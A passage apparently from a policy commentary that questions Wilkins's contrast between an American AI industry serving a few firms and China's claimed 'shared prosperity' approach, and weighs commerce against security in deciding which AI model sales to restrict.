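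Wilkins does not really address this overlap. He contrasts an American industry that serves a few powerful companies with a Chinese policy of "shared prosperity" through cheap models. He bases the second description partly on a Chinese diplomat's remark that AI is a common asset of mankind, which is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if other countries depended on its models. China's reported interest in restricting access to its best models suggests that it, too, treats AI as a strategic asset.

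The distinction between commerce and security is most useful for deciding which sales to restrict. If a vendor sells only banking exercises, the security case for applying McCaul's condition to it is weak, but the competitive case is fairly straightforward.
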